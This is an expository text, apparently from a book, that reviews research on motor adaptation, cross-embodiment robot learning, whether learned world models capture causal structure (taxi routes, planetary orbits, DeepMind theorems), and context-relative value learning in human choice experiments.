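The experiments leave little doubt that infants in a new posture can repeat errors they had stopped making in the old one. Adolph's stronger claim, that almost nothing carries over from one posture to the next, is much less certain. Testing it would require new walkers of the same age who had crawled for different lengths of time, tested in a harness with no chance to sit down.

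### Reaching against an artificial force

Adults rarely get a new posture, but an experimenter can change what happens when they move an arm. In *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task* (1994), Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi had people hold the handle of a robot arm and reach for targets. As the hand moved, the robot pushed it with a force

F = Bv,

where v is the hand's velocity and B is a matrix that sets the strength and direction of the push for each direction of movement. A hand at rest feels nothing, so people can discover the force only by moving.

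Their first reaches bent badly off course. With practice, the paths became nearly as straight as they had been without the force. When the robot stopped pushing, the hand veered the other way, roughly mirroring the first errors.

This aftereffect shows how people had solved the problem. They could have stiffened the whole arm, which reduces the effect of any push. But a stiff arm would have kept moving straight when the force disappeared. Suppose instead that the person learns an estimate B̂ of the matrix and produces the opposite force, −B̂v. The force left over is then

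(B − B̂)v.

At the start, B̂ is zero and the full push Bv bends the path. After practice, B̂ is close to B and the person cancels almost all of the push. When the robot stops pushing, B drops to zero and the person's compensating force, −B̂v, pushes the hand the other way. The learner had formed a small world model, a prediction of the force on each movement, and kept using it after it became wrong. The prism experiments gave a similar result for the mapping from sight to movement.

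Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi also found that people who had practised in one part of the space in front of them showed aftereffects in another part, where the robot had never pushed them. The participants had therefore learned more than which forces they felt at which places.

The push a person expects with the arm in a new position depends on the coordinates in which they learned the force. For example, a robot might push a person's hand to the right when the hand moves forward, and forward when the hand moves to the right. The person then turns the whole arm 90° to the left at the shoulder, keeping the elbow at the same angle. If they learned the force in the coordinates of the room, they still expect a push to the right when reaching forward. If they learned it as a relation between joint movements and joint forces, they expect a push to the left and would make the opposite correction, because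 reaching forward now takes the joint movement that used to carry the hand to the right, and the push that went with that movement now points left instead of forward.

In the experiment, the aftereffects fitted joint coordinates better than the coordinates of the hand in space. Learning in joint coordinates works well for changes in the body, such as a heavier forearm or a tired muscle, because they stay with the arm wherever it moves, but it works poorly for an external force such as a current of water.

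### What robots with different bodies can share

Joint coordinates cause trouble when the arm itself is different. Take an arm with two links of lengths l₁ and l₂, and an elbow bent by an angle θ, where 0° means that the arm is straight. The distance d from shoulder to hand is given by

d² = l₁² + l₂² + 2 l₁ l₂ cos θ.

If a robot arm has two 30 cm links and its elbow is bent at 90°, its hand is 42 cm from its shoulder. With a 40 cm forearm, the same elbow angle puts the hand at 50 cm, almost 8 cm too far. The elbow has to bend to 107° to bring the hand back to 42 cm. A policy that outputs joint angles has to learn these new angles, but a policy that outputs hand positions doesn't if a formula calculates the angles from the hand position and the new link lengths.

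Hand positions don't remove every difference between arms. A target at 65 cm is within reach of the second arm but not the first. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a motion one arm can make may be out of reach for another. Two arms can also reach the same point but press on it with different force. Many controllers act roughly like a spring between the commanded position and the actual one. If a policy commands a position 1 cm below a tabletop, an arm with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre presses with 2 newtons, about the weight of 200 g. An arm ten times as stiff presses with about the weight of 2 kg.

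*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys this problem for large robot models trained on data from many sources. It defines the embodiment gap as the difference between what robots can reuse and what a particular robot can execute. The gap includes only the work that a change of body creates, so adapting the same robot to new lighting doesn't count. The table shows the survey's five kinds of reusable knowledge for lifting a cup, ordered from furthest from physical movement to closest.

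| What robots can share | For the cup | What the new robot still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Task meaning | Find the cup, grasp it, lift it | Skills that carry out each step |
| Perception | Where the handle is | A way to approach and hold it |
| Object motion | The path the cup should follow | A place for the gripper and enough pressure |
| Actions and skills | The path the gripper should follow | Commands that its controller interprets correctly, within its reach |
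| A description of the body | How the joints connect | Adjustment for friction, slipping and the controller's real response |

The first three rows carry over well because they mostly describe the task and the cup. They are also the furthest from motor commands. For example, Track2Act predicts from video how points on an object should move, and any robot can use that prediction. But a gripper of a different shape may let the cup slip even when the predicted path is right, so each robot still needs its own policy and a way to correct errors during contact.

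Domae and colleagues sorted 21 methods or groups of methods by what they share and by the main work that remains on the new robot. That work could be connecting a plan to available skills, matching the model's outputs to the controller, making stable contact, or stopping safely and recovering from failure. Three researchers sorted the methods independently, and all three agreed on what was shared for 16 of the 21 but on the remaining work for only 10. Most of the disagreements were over whether the remaining work was matching the controller or making contact, which are hard to separate in practice. OpenVLA, one of the models in the camera tests, still needs its outputs matched to the new robot's controller. For UMI and ALOHA, two systems for recording human demonstrations, the main remaining work is turning the recorded motion into stable contact.

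None of the 21 methods fell into the category for safety and recovery. Domae and colleagues take this to mean that recovery is not yet a central research goal, not that anyone has solved it. The sorting rule may also have contributed. Each method got only one main stage, and when work remained on both the controller and contact, the rule favoured whichever came first. Recovery is the last stage, so a method could leave much of it undone and still appear under an earlier one.

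The survey also explains why success rates are a poor way to compare robots. Papers often report only the success rate and leave out the work needed to reach it. Two systems may both succeed 80% of the time, one without any adjustment and the other after weeks in which engineers realigned cameras, collected new demonstrations and stopped unsafe movements by hand.

People disagree about how much of this work will become unnecessary as models are trained on more data. The roboticist Ken Goldberg, whose argument Domae and colleagues discuss, points out that the internet has plenty of text and pictures but no comparable supply of data pairing what a robot saw with the commands it received. He expects useful data to accumulate only once conventional engineering has made robots reliable enough to use. Ai, Christensen and Su (2026), in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, expect more from learning.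 They accept that hand-designed links between bodies, such as a shared format for gripper movements, help in the short run. But each link builds in an assumption. The gripper format assumes that describing the gripper's path is enough, which fails when a task needs the whole body. They would rather train on many more kinds of body and let the model learn what the bodies have in common.

Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration that combined recordings from many laboratories and robots in 2023, was the first large test of pooling robot data. When a robot had little data of its own, a fairly small model trained on the pooled data did better than the methods the robot's laboratory had developed. When a robot already had plenty, the same model did no better than one trained on that robot's data alone, and only a much larger model gained from the pooling. These tests mostly used robots that were already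 in the pool, so they show that data from other robots can help a familiar robot but are much weaker evidence about new ones.

Ai and colleagues cite more recent simulations in which policies controlled unfamiliar walking robots and robot hands without further training. For walking robots, training on more kinds of body widened the range of robots a policy could control more than adding data from the same bodies did. Policies trained with varied hands and tools could also adapt to new ones. Ai and colleagues describe these results as early support and do not report the size of the effects. Existing collections contain only around a hundred different bodies, and it is still unclear how well gains in simulation carry over to real machines.

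Such results are also hard to compare, because an "unseen" robot might have a slightly longer forearm or a completely different hand, and the model may have had a description of the new body or recordings of it doing other tasks. Ai and colleagues want studies to report these details and to separate two kinds of success. In one, the robot makes the same movement with different joint commands, as the arm with the longer forearm does when it bends its elbow to 107°. In the other, the robot has to reach the goal in a different way. For example, a robot that can't shake a garment fast enough to unfold it may have to unfold it slowly, one part at a time. Infants sometimes manage the second kind. At Burnay's real cliff, 12 of the 28 walkers who avoided falling got down from the platform safely, which they could do by turning round, lying on their bellies and going feet first.

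## Whether a learned world model holds outside its training data

A robot given a longer forearm needs a new world model because its body has changed. A world model can also fail when the body and sensors stay the same. Several rules can fit every case a learner has met and still give different predictions for the next one, so the model may have predicted well in the learning setting without containing the rule that produced the data.

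### A cue that accompanies the cause

Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, gives the example of a self-driving car at a traffic light. When the light turns green, the car in the next lane moves off. The self-driving car may learn to accelerate in response to that car, when it should respond to the light.

Let x₁ be 1 if the light is green and 0 if it is red, let x₂ be 1 if the neighbour moves and 0 if it stays, and let y be 1 if the crossing traffic has stopped. The learner predicts y with

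ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

A learner predicts whether the road is clear (y) from whether the light is green (x₁) and whether a neighbour sets off (x₂), using the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The true rule is y = x₁. If the neighbour always moved exactly when the light was green, x₁ and x₂ were equal throughout training, and any two weights that add up to 1 predict perfectly. When an impatient neighbour then sets off on red, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so the prediction equals w₂. A learner with the weights (1, 0) correctly predicts 0, while one with (0, 1) wrongly predicts 1. A learner that started with both weights at zero and always adjusted them equally has ended up at (0.5, 0.5) and predicts 0.5. More data of the same kind would not have shown which weights were right, because all three learners fit it perfectly.

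A few exceptions in training would rule out everything but (1, 0) here. But exceptions don't always favour relying on the cause. Suppose that red and green are equally common, that glare makes the camera misread the light 5% of the time, and that the neighbour is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the glare. Only the camera is wrong in 0.05 × 0.98 = 4.9% of cases, and only the neighbour is wrong in 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9%. When the two disagree, the neighbour is therefore right 72% of the time, so the most accurate policy is to follow the neighbour. Training for accuracy would select that policy, but in a city where neighbours are wrong 30% of the time, it would fail 30% of the time, while following the camera would still fail only 5% of the time.

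A correlational model stores which things occur together. A causal model also predicts what happens if someone changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Researchers write this kind of change as do(x). In the first version of the example, the probability that the traffic has stopped, given that the neighbour moves, is 1. If the light is green half the time, the probability given do(neighbour moves) is 0.5, because pushing the neighbour forward has no effect on the light.

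Ghosh separated cause and cue by having the demonstrators take a random action with probability σ and the expert's action otherwise. In three simulated coordination tasks with two to four agents, world models trained on more random actions made smaller errors when the agents' policies later changed. Under adversarial policies, errors fell by up to a factor of 100. Across 1,240 trained models, those with a more accurate causal graph also predicted better, but this link disappeared among models with the same σ. A network without a graph did equally well on the same data, although a graph helped when part of the state was hidden or the layout was new. Most of the benefit thus came from varied data. However, the tasks were simple, and real cars could not be allowed to act at random in traffic to collect such data.

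### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a network that gives good directions has learned a street map. They represented each taxi ride in Manhattan as a start, a destination and a list of turns, and trained GPT-2-type networks to predict the next turn. One network was trained only on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if traffic changed the effective street lengths, and a third on random walks through the streets.

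All three did very well by the usual measures. Almost every next turn they predicted was legal, and a simple readout of their internal activity correctly identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. For new pairs of start and destination, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

A variant of the game Connect-4 shows why legal next steps are weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random and stores nothing about the board still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

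Vafa and colleagues therefore added stricter tests. When two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. When they lead to different places, it should identify the continuations that are possible from one and not the other. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, though a route to the destination always remained available.

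| Training routes | Same place, same continuations | Different places, differences found | Valid routes without detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The failures with detours make sense, because shortest routes contain no wrong turns to recover from, whereas random walks contain many. The random-walk network was also much larger than the first network and had about 39 times as much training data, but size and data can't fully explain its better performance. The network trained on routes with traffic was equally large and had 14 times as much data as the first, yet it handled detours no better than the first did.

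The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the incoherence. Still, this network handled detours well, so a model can evidently cope with one kind of change without a coherent map. The test of coherence was strict, however, because it counted any turn with a probability above 1% as allowed.

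These were small networks trained only on directions, so they provide little evidence about what a large model in 2026 knows of Manhattan. The same study also tested language models of the time on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. Another test checked whether it allowed the same continuations after different clues that left the same seating arrangements possible, and there it scored only 21%.

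### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that also applies to other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would get from the first kind of knowledge to the second. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for).

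The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. A few examples should have been enough if it had already represented the relevant masses, distances and velocities, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on a cosine of a cosine of one mass. The same search found the correct law when a model received the true masses and positions directly.

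That comparison is somewhat unfair. In Newton's theory, a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, because a heavier planet feels a larger force but also needs a larger force to accelerate. The orbits therefore contain little information about the planet's mass, which is part of the force formula. But the mass stays constant along an orbit, so this missing information doesn't explain why the predicted force failed to vary as 1/r².

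A test with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn enough to predict which next steps are allowed. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict legal moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The original training had rewarded the network mainly for distinguishing boards that allow different next moves.

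In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the orbit failure came largely from two design choices. The first was how positions were coded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of initially random numbers, so neighbouring bins started out as unrelated as distant ones. After training, the best linear readout of a position from these numbers had an R² of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions this badly can hardly compute r. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions in training so that small errors would not build up.

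The second choice was how much of the past the network could see. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's rule gives approximately

next position = 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

Two positions are enough if the network can work out the acceleration. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions, they could read the force from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. The network with the longer memory also predicted orbits more accurately, so, as in the glare example, the most accurate predictor in training was not the one that represented the cause.

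The difference would matter if something knocked a planet into a new orbit. A learner that uses the last two positions could predict correctly almost at once, while one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one for a long time. Liu and colleagues speculate that models like Newton's generalise better to unfamiliar cases. Their setting was easier, because every planet circled the same sun and the network never had to infer a mass. Even when researchers can read a force out of a network, the network may not use that force in a new task, which is what the 2025 study had tested. The reply shows that this type of network can represent the force, and that whether it does depends on choices made before training.

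### What success in many settings implies

The taxi and orbit networks could score well without learning the underlying rule. Two theorems from Google DeepMind identify conditions under which an agent must learn the rule to score well.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a setting as a causal network, made up of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its payoff depends on the decision and the variables. A shift changes one or more variables without regard to the others, for instance by fixing a value or flipping it. A shift can also be a mixture that makes one change with some probability and another otherwise. The agent's regret is the expected payoff it loses compared with the best possible policy.

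Suppose that the agent's regret is at most δ under every such mixture. Then for almost all decision tasks of this kind, its policies determine an approximate causal network of everything that influences the payoff. Each probability P′ in this network differs from the true P by a limited amount,

|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. An agent with no regret gives the exact network, and one with some regret may leave weak causal links undetected. Conversely, anyone who has an approximate causal network can calculate policies with low regret.

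The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the self-driving car earns 1 point for crossing if the other traffic has stopped, loses 3 if it has not, and gets 0 for waiting. If P is the probability that the traffic has stopped, the expected score for crossing is P − 3(1 − P) = 4P − 3, so the best policy is to cross when P is above 0.75. An experimenter hides the light and tells the car that she will set it to green with probability m and otherwise keep the crossing traffic moving. If p is the unknown probability that traffic stops when someone sets the light to green, then P = mp. If the car begins to cross at m = 0.8, then p = 0.75/0.8 ≈ 0.94. The experimenter could use similar mixtures, in which she pushes the neighbour forward or holds it back, to find out whether the neighbour has any effect.

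The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables the payoff depends on. This fits forecasting and classification but excludes most of what a robot does. The theorem also assumes that the best decision varies with the setting and that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Above all, the proof uses the agent's policies under all the mixtures. Testing the agent in one setting reveals only one policy, which is usually consistent with many causal networks, including one in which the neighbour controls the traffic.

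Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered many goals in one environment instead of many environments. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes completely, and its dynamics never change. The agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If n is at least 2, the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

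|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For the robot at the fork, which reached the prize on the left with probability 0.9, a δ of 0.1 gives a maximum error of 0.14 at n = 11 and 0.045 at n = 101.

The proof again uses a switch in the robot's choice. The robot is given two goals and needs to achieve only one. The first is to go left 100 times and find the prize at most r times, and the second is to go left 100 times and find it more than r times. A competent robot pursues the second goal when r is 50 and the first when r is 95. It switches at about r = 90, which shows that P is about 0.9. The switching point is less precise if the robot sometimes chooses badly, which is why the bound includes δ.

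Richens and colleagues tried a version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't strictly apply. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action causes an accident 1% of the time, then with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 the permitted error is 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability of the accident. An agent could therefore meet the conditions without having learned anything about the accident. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes have no guarantee, and a second theorem proves that their policies need not contain any information about the probabilities. To choose the better side for a single step, the robot needs to know only that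 left succeeds more often than right. It would make the same choice whether the success probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.5 and 0.1. The taxi networks don't contradict the main theorem, because reaching a destination is a single sub-goal and the theorem requires at least two in sequence.

If an agent satisfies every condition, this shows only that its policy contains the dynamics of the environment in which it was tested. Those dynamics may change, and predicting the effects can require causal knowledge that the agent didn't need before. If the light and the neighbour always change within the same time step, the agent can plan well in ordinary traffic without knowing which one causes the other to change, but it needs to know this once someone holds the neighbour back. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning, or what the agent would have to learn if part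 of the state were hidden.

### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much watching an agent in only one setting reveals about how it will behave in a new one. The paper favours the observer by assuming that the agent knows exactly what its actions cause in the old setting, that it always takes the action it expects to be best, and that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve.

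Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between treatments A and B. In the old setting, two patients in five have good blood pressure. The system then moves to patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues built two causal models that agree on everything observable in the old setting. The percentages of patients who do well follow from the models' equations.

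| Treatment | Old setting, both models | With the second drug, first model | With the second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose B for the new patients, and a system with the second model would choose A. A system's choices in the old setting don't show which model it has. The models can differ because nobody has seen what the second drug does to the three in five patients who used to have poor blood pressure.

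The old data do, however, limit how often A and B could succeed in the new setting. In the old setting, 40% of all patients had good blood pressure and did well on B, so B would succeed at least 40% of the time in the new setting, even if every unobserved case turned out badly. For A, the corresponding group was 20% of patients, so A would succeed 80% of the time if the unobserved 60% all turned out well. Since A's maximum is higher than B's minimum, the observer can't rule out that the system would choose A. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had good blood pressure in the old setting, and that among them B always worked and A worked half the time. B would then succeed at least 90% of the time and A at most 45% + 10% = 55%, so the observer could be sure that the system would choose B.

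Bellot and colleagues prove that a comparison of this kind is exact for shifts that fix the value of some variables. Whenever the worst case for one action is no better than the best case for another, there is a model that fits all the old behaviour and in which the second action is at least as good as the first. So behaviour in the old setting is informative about the new one mainly when the new conditions were already common there. Observers of real systems can usually infer less, because they can't be sure that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions even in the old setting.

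### Finding the error that caused a failure

Every learned world model contains errors, most of them harmless. In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of models for robots and vehicles, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a believable prediction doesn't prove that the model has captured the effects of actions or that it improves decisions. Low average prediction error doesn't prove this either, because a model can be accurate at nearly every step but wrong at the one that matters.

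*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, a May 2026 technical report by Li, Lee and colleagues, describes a way to find that step. In one test, a Pong policy scored the maximum of 21 in its world model, but only 15 in a version of the game that stood in for the real world and sometimes blacked out the screen. The screen went black 15 times in about 1,750 steps. Only two of those blackouts lowered the score, and they did so more than 50 steps later. Someone comparing the two runs by eye would have flagged all 15 blackouts.

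The method replays the failed run with the world model's dynamics substituted at some steps and measures how the score changes. It gives each step a Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the step's contribution over every possible order of substitutions. Suppose repairing blackout A alone leaves the score at 15, repairing B alone raises it to 19, and repairing both raises it to 21. Repairing A adds 0 points if done first and 2 if done second, so A's credit is the average, 1. Repairing B adds 4 points if done first and 6 if done second, so B's credit is 5. The two credits add up to the 6 points gained by repairing both.

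A run of 1,750 steps has 2¹⁷⁵⁰ possible sets of substitutions, far too many to try. Li and colleagues therefore test large blocks first, discard those that make no difference, and divide the rest. They can isolate the two blackouts in 11 rounds of halving. This works if only a few steps matter and their effects don't cancel. If one blackout lost a point and another in the same block won one, the block could appear to make no difference, and the search would discard both.

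In tests on three families of games, the method located errors better than earlier methods and needed fewer simulated runs, but the researchers had inserted those errors into simulators. A learned world model may instead be slightly wrong at almost every step, so a failure could come from hundreds of small errors rather than from any single step. The method also needs a recorded failure to start from, so it can't find an error that has not yet caused a failure in the target setting.

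## Values learned relative to the available options

A learner can predict outcomes correctly and still choose badly in a new setting, because the value it stored for an option may depend on what else was available at the time. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham, 2017) gives the example of someone who usually eats in mediocre restaurants, where the wine is either very poor or passable. In a new restaurant, this person may order the passable wine again instead of a better one they have only drunk alongside other very good wines.

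### Rescaling outcomes within a context

Researchers use the word "context" for a group of options that a learner repeatedly chooses among, and they describe two ways in which it can affect value. In reference-point centering, the learner judges an outcome by its distance from a reference point that depends on the context. Losing nothing then counts as a success where the usual alternative is losing a euro. In range adaptation, the learner stretches or shrinks outcomes so that the gap between the worst and the best in the context always counts the same. One formula does both:

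rescaled outcome = (outcome − minimum) / (maximum − minimum),

where the minimum and maximum are those of the learning context. Subtracting the minimum does the centering, and dividing by the range does the adaptation. If the possible outcomes are losing €1 and losing nothing, the formula gives 0 for the loss and 1 for avoiding it.

In the standard experiment, people repeatedly choose between two abstract symbols and see how many points each would have given. One symbol gives 10 points 75% of the time and the other gives 10 points 25% of the time, so they are worth 7.5 and 2.5 points on average. Another pair has the same odds but a prize of 1 point, so its symbols are worth 0.75 and 0.25. The formula turns a prize of 10 and a prize of 1 into the same number, 1, so both pairs end up with values of 0.75 and 0.25.

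A learner that stores only these rescaled values chooses well as long as the pairs stay together. The experimenter then offers the symbol worth 2.5 against the one worth 0.75, without showing any more outcomes. The learner has stored their values as 0.25 and 0.75, so it picks the worse one and loses 1.75 points per choice on average.

Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment with 561 people in 11 countries and reported it in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the populations psychologists usually study.) During learning, people chose the better symbol about 80% of the time in both kinds of pair. They then chose between options in new pairs, first from memory and then with the options shown as lotteries, with the prizes and odds written out.

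| New pairing | After rescaling | Chose the better option from memory | Chose it with the odds written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 or 0.25 | 0.75 or 0.25 | 70% | 90% |
| 7.5 or 0.75 | 0.75 or 0.75 | 56% | 90% |
| 2.5 or 0.75 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 33% | 60% |

Complete rescaling predicts that people will prefer the better symbol in the top row, be indifferent in the middle row and prefer the worse symbol in the bottom row, which is close to what they did. In the lotteries, where people could read the odds, most choices went to the riskier, better option. This helps to rule out caution, rather than rescaling, as the reason for preferring a safer 75% chance of 1 point to a 25% chance of 10.

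Choices from memory in the bottom row were below 50% in every country, but attitudes to the written lotteries varied between countries. Anlló and colleagues conclude that this way of coding rewards is hardcoded in human cognition. This conclusion goes further than the data, because a bias can be common to adults in 11 countries without being innate. The participants were also fairly young, averaging 24 years old.

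Rescaling isn't always this complete. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, gave 60 people some pairs with outcomes of €1 and others with outcomes of 10 cents. In the later test, people chose the better 10-cent symbol, worth 7.5 cents, 71% of the times it appeared. They chose the worse €1 symbol, worth 25 cents, only 41% of the time. Yet they had learned the €1 pairs somewhat better than the 10-cent pairs, which would not happen if the two looked identical to them. A mixture fitted their choices best:

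learned outcome = ω × rescaled outcome + (1 − ω) × actual outcome,

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. With amounts in euros, the worse €1 symbol averages 0.25 whatever the weight, because its rescaled and actual values are the same. The better 10-cent symbol averages 0.75ω + 0.075(1 − ω), which exceeds 0.25 once ω is above 0.26. A modest amount of rescaling is therefore enough to reverse the preference. When Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, fitted a mathematically equivalent model to the same data, the average weight was 0.55.

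### Comparing an option with its partner

Klein and colleagues found a preference that the range formula can't explain. In an experiment with 21 people, symbol A paid a reward 60% of the time and its partner 10%, while symbol C paid 80% of the time and its partner 70%. When people first had to choose between A and C, they tended to choose A. Every symbol paid either a fixed reward or nothing, so both pairs had the same minimum and maximum, and rescaling would have changed nothing. Klein and colleagues propose that people learn the difference between the two outcomes in a pair, which averages 0.5 in favor of A and 0.1 in favor of C.

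Two earlier experiments, with 30 and 24 people, tested whether suddenly pairing the symbols with new partners had confused participants. People chose at chance between a symbol that paid 70% of the time and one that paid 50%, when each had paid 20 percentage points more often than its old partner. Confusion could produce that result. But when two symbols had paid equally often, people preferred the one whose old partner had paid less often, and confusion would not favour either symbol.

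The group of 24 did the task in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The researchers looked mainly at the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is thought to update values using prediction errors, the differences between the reward received and the reward expected. A learner of differences needs only one error for each pair:

error = (chosen outcome − unchosen outcome) − expected difference.

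Activity in the striatum rose with the chosen outcome, fell with the unchosen one, and was lower when the person expected a larger difference between the two. Klein and colleagues found no region whose activity could have updated the absolute values of both options. However, fMRI is slow, and they point out that it would miss an absolute signal that the brain quickly converts into a relative one. The partial rescaling in Bavard's experiment also suggests that people keep some information about absolute amounts.

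Showing people the outcomes of both options invites them to compare, so in *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, Barakchian, Vahabie and Nili Ahmadabadi (2022) showed 35 people only the outcome of the symbol they chose. Another 42 people saw both outcomes. Two symbols each paid 64 points on average, but one was paired with a symbol that averaged 54 points and the other with one that averaged 44. When people first chose between the two 64-point symbols, 65% of those who had seen only one outcome and 66% of those who had seen both preferred the one that had been paired with the 44-point symbol.

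The researchers explain the result in the first group with a model in which a good outcome raises the value of the chosen symbol and lowers that of its partner. But the evidence is weak. Across all four repetitions of the choice, the preference was no longer statistically significant in either group, and people's estimates of what the two symbols paid did not differ reliably.

Other animals also show relative value biases. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) lists rodents, birds and insects among them, citing work by Pompilio and Kacelnik for birds. Klein and colleagues describe an experiment in which honeybees trained to expect a 50% sugar solution were more likely to abandon a 20% solution than bees that had known only the 20% one. This experiment is related to those with symbols but tests something different, because the bees compared a reward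 with an earlier one rather than with another available option.

### Which rescaling people use

Until recently, most theorists assumed divisive normalization, in which the learner divides each outcome by the sum of all the outcomes in the context. This rule and the range formula make similar predictions for pairs of options but different predictions for groups of three. For a pair with average outcomes of 14 and 50, divisive normalization gives the best option a value of 50/64 = 0.78. For a group of three with average outcomes of 14, 32 and 50, it gives the best option only 50/96 = 0.52. The range formula gives the best option a value of 1 in both cases.

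In *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, Bavard and Palminteri (2023) used groups like these in eight experiments with 500 people. In the later test of the first experiment, people chose the best options from groups of three slightly more often than the best options from pairs, the opposite of what division predicts. Based on all eight experiments, Bavard and Palminteri rejected division in favour of the range formula.

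The range formula did not fit all the results either. People chose options worth 86 more often than options worth 50, although each had been the best in its own context. Partial rescaling would explain this. The middle option's poor result is harder to explain, because the formula places it halfway between the worst and the best, at (32 − 14)/(50 − 14) = 0.5, but it did hardly better than the worst. Making people choose it on some trials did not change the result, so they weren't merely ignoring it. Bavard and Palminteri suggest that a further, nonlinear step pushes middle values down.

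### Why a learner might rescale

The usual defence of rescaling is that a brain has limited capacity. Neurons can fire only so fast and their responses are noisy, so a fixed scale that covered everything from cents to hundreds of euros would leave little room to distinguish two small amounts. A common model of noisy choice shows the effect. The probability of picking the better of two options is

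1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the difference between their values and β sets how closely choices follow values. Suppose a learner with absolute values picks the better symbol 80% of the time when the two differ by 5 points. With the same β, it would do so only 53% of the time when they differ by 0.5. A learner that rescales sees a difference of 0.5 in both pairs and can reach 80% in both, as Anlló's participants did.

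Centering helps people learn to avoid losses. Someone who avoids a loss receives nothing, and an outcome of zero gives a simple learner nothing to reinforce. If avoiding the loss counts as 1, the learner can learn from it as from any other reward. Bavard's participants learned to avoid losses as well as they learned to win money. But centered values can mislead people when they compare options from different contexts. In data from 75 people that Molinaro and Collins reanalysed, participants had to choose between the better symbol of a losing pair and the worse symbol of a winning pair. They chose the second only 40% of the time, although it was worth more.

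This defence explains why a learner would rescale values, but not why it can't undo the rescaling later. To undo it, the learner would only need to store the minimum and maximum of each context. For the symbol remembered as 0.25 in a context that ran from 0 to 10, the learner could calculate 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and choose correctly.

### Rewards for reaching a goal

Molinaro and Collins offer a different explanation, which is that people reward themselves for reaching a goal. In these experiments the goal is to pick the best option available, so the learner adds a bonus to the outcome itself:

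learned outcome = ω × goal reached + (1 − ω) × actual outcome.

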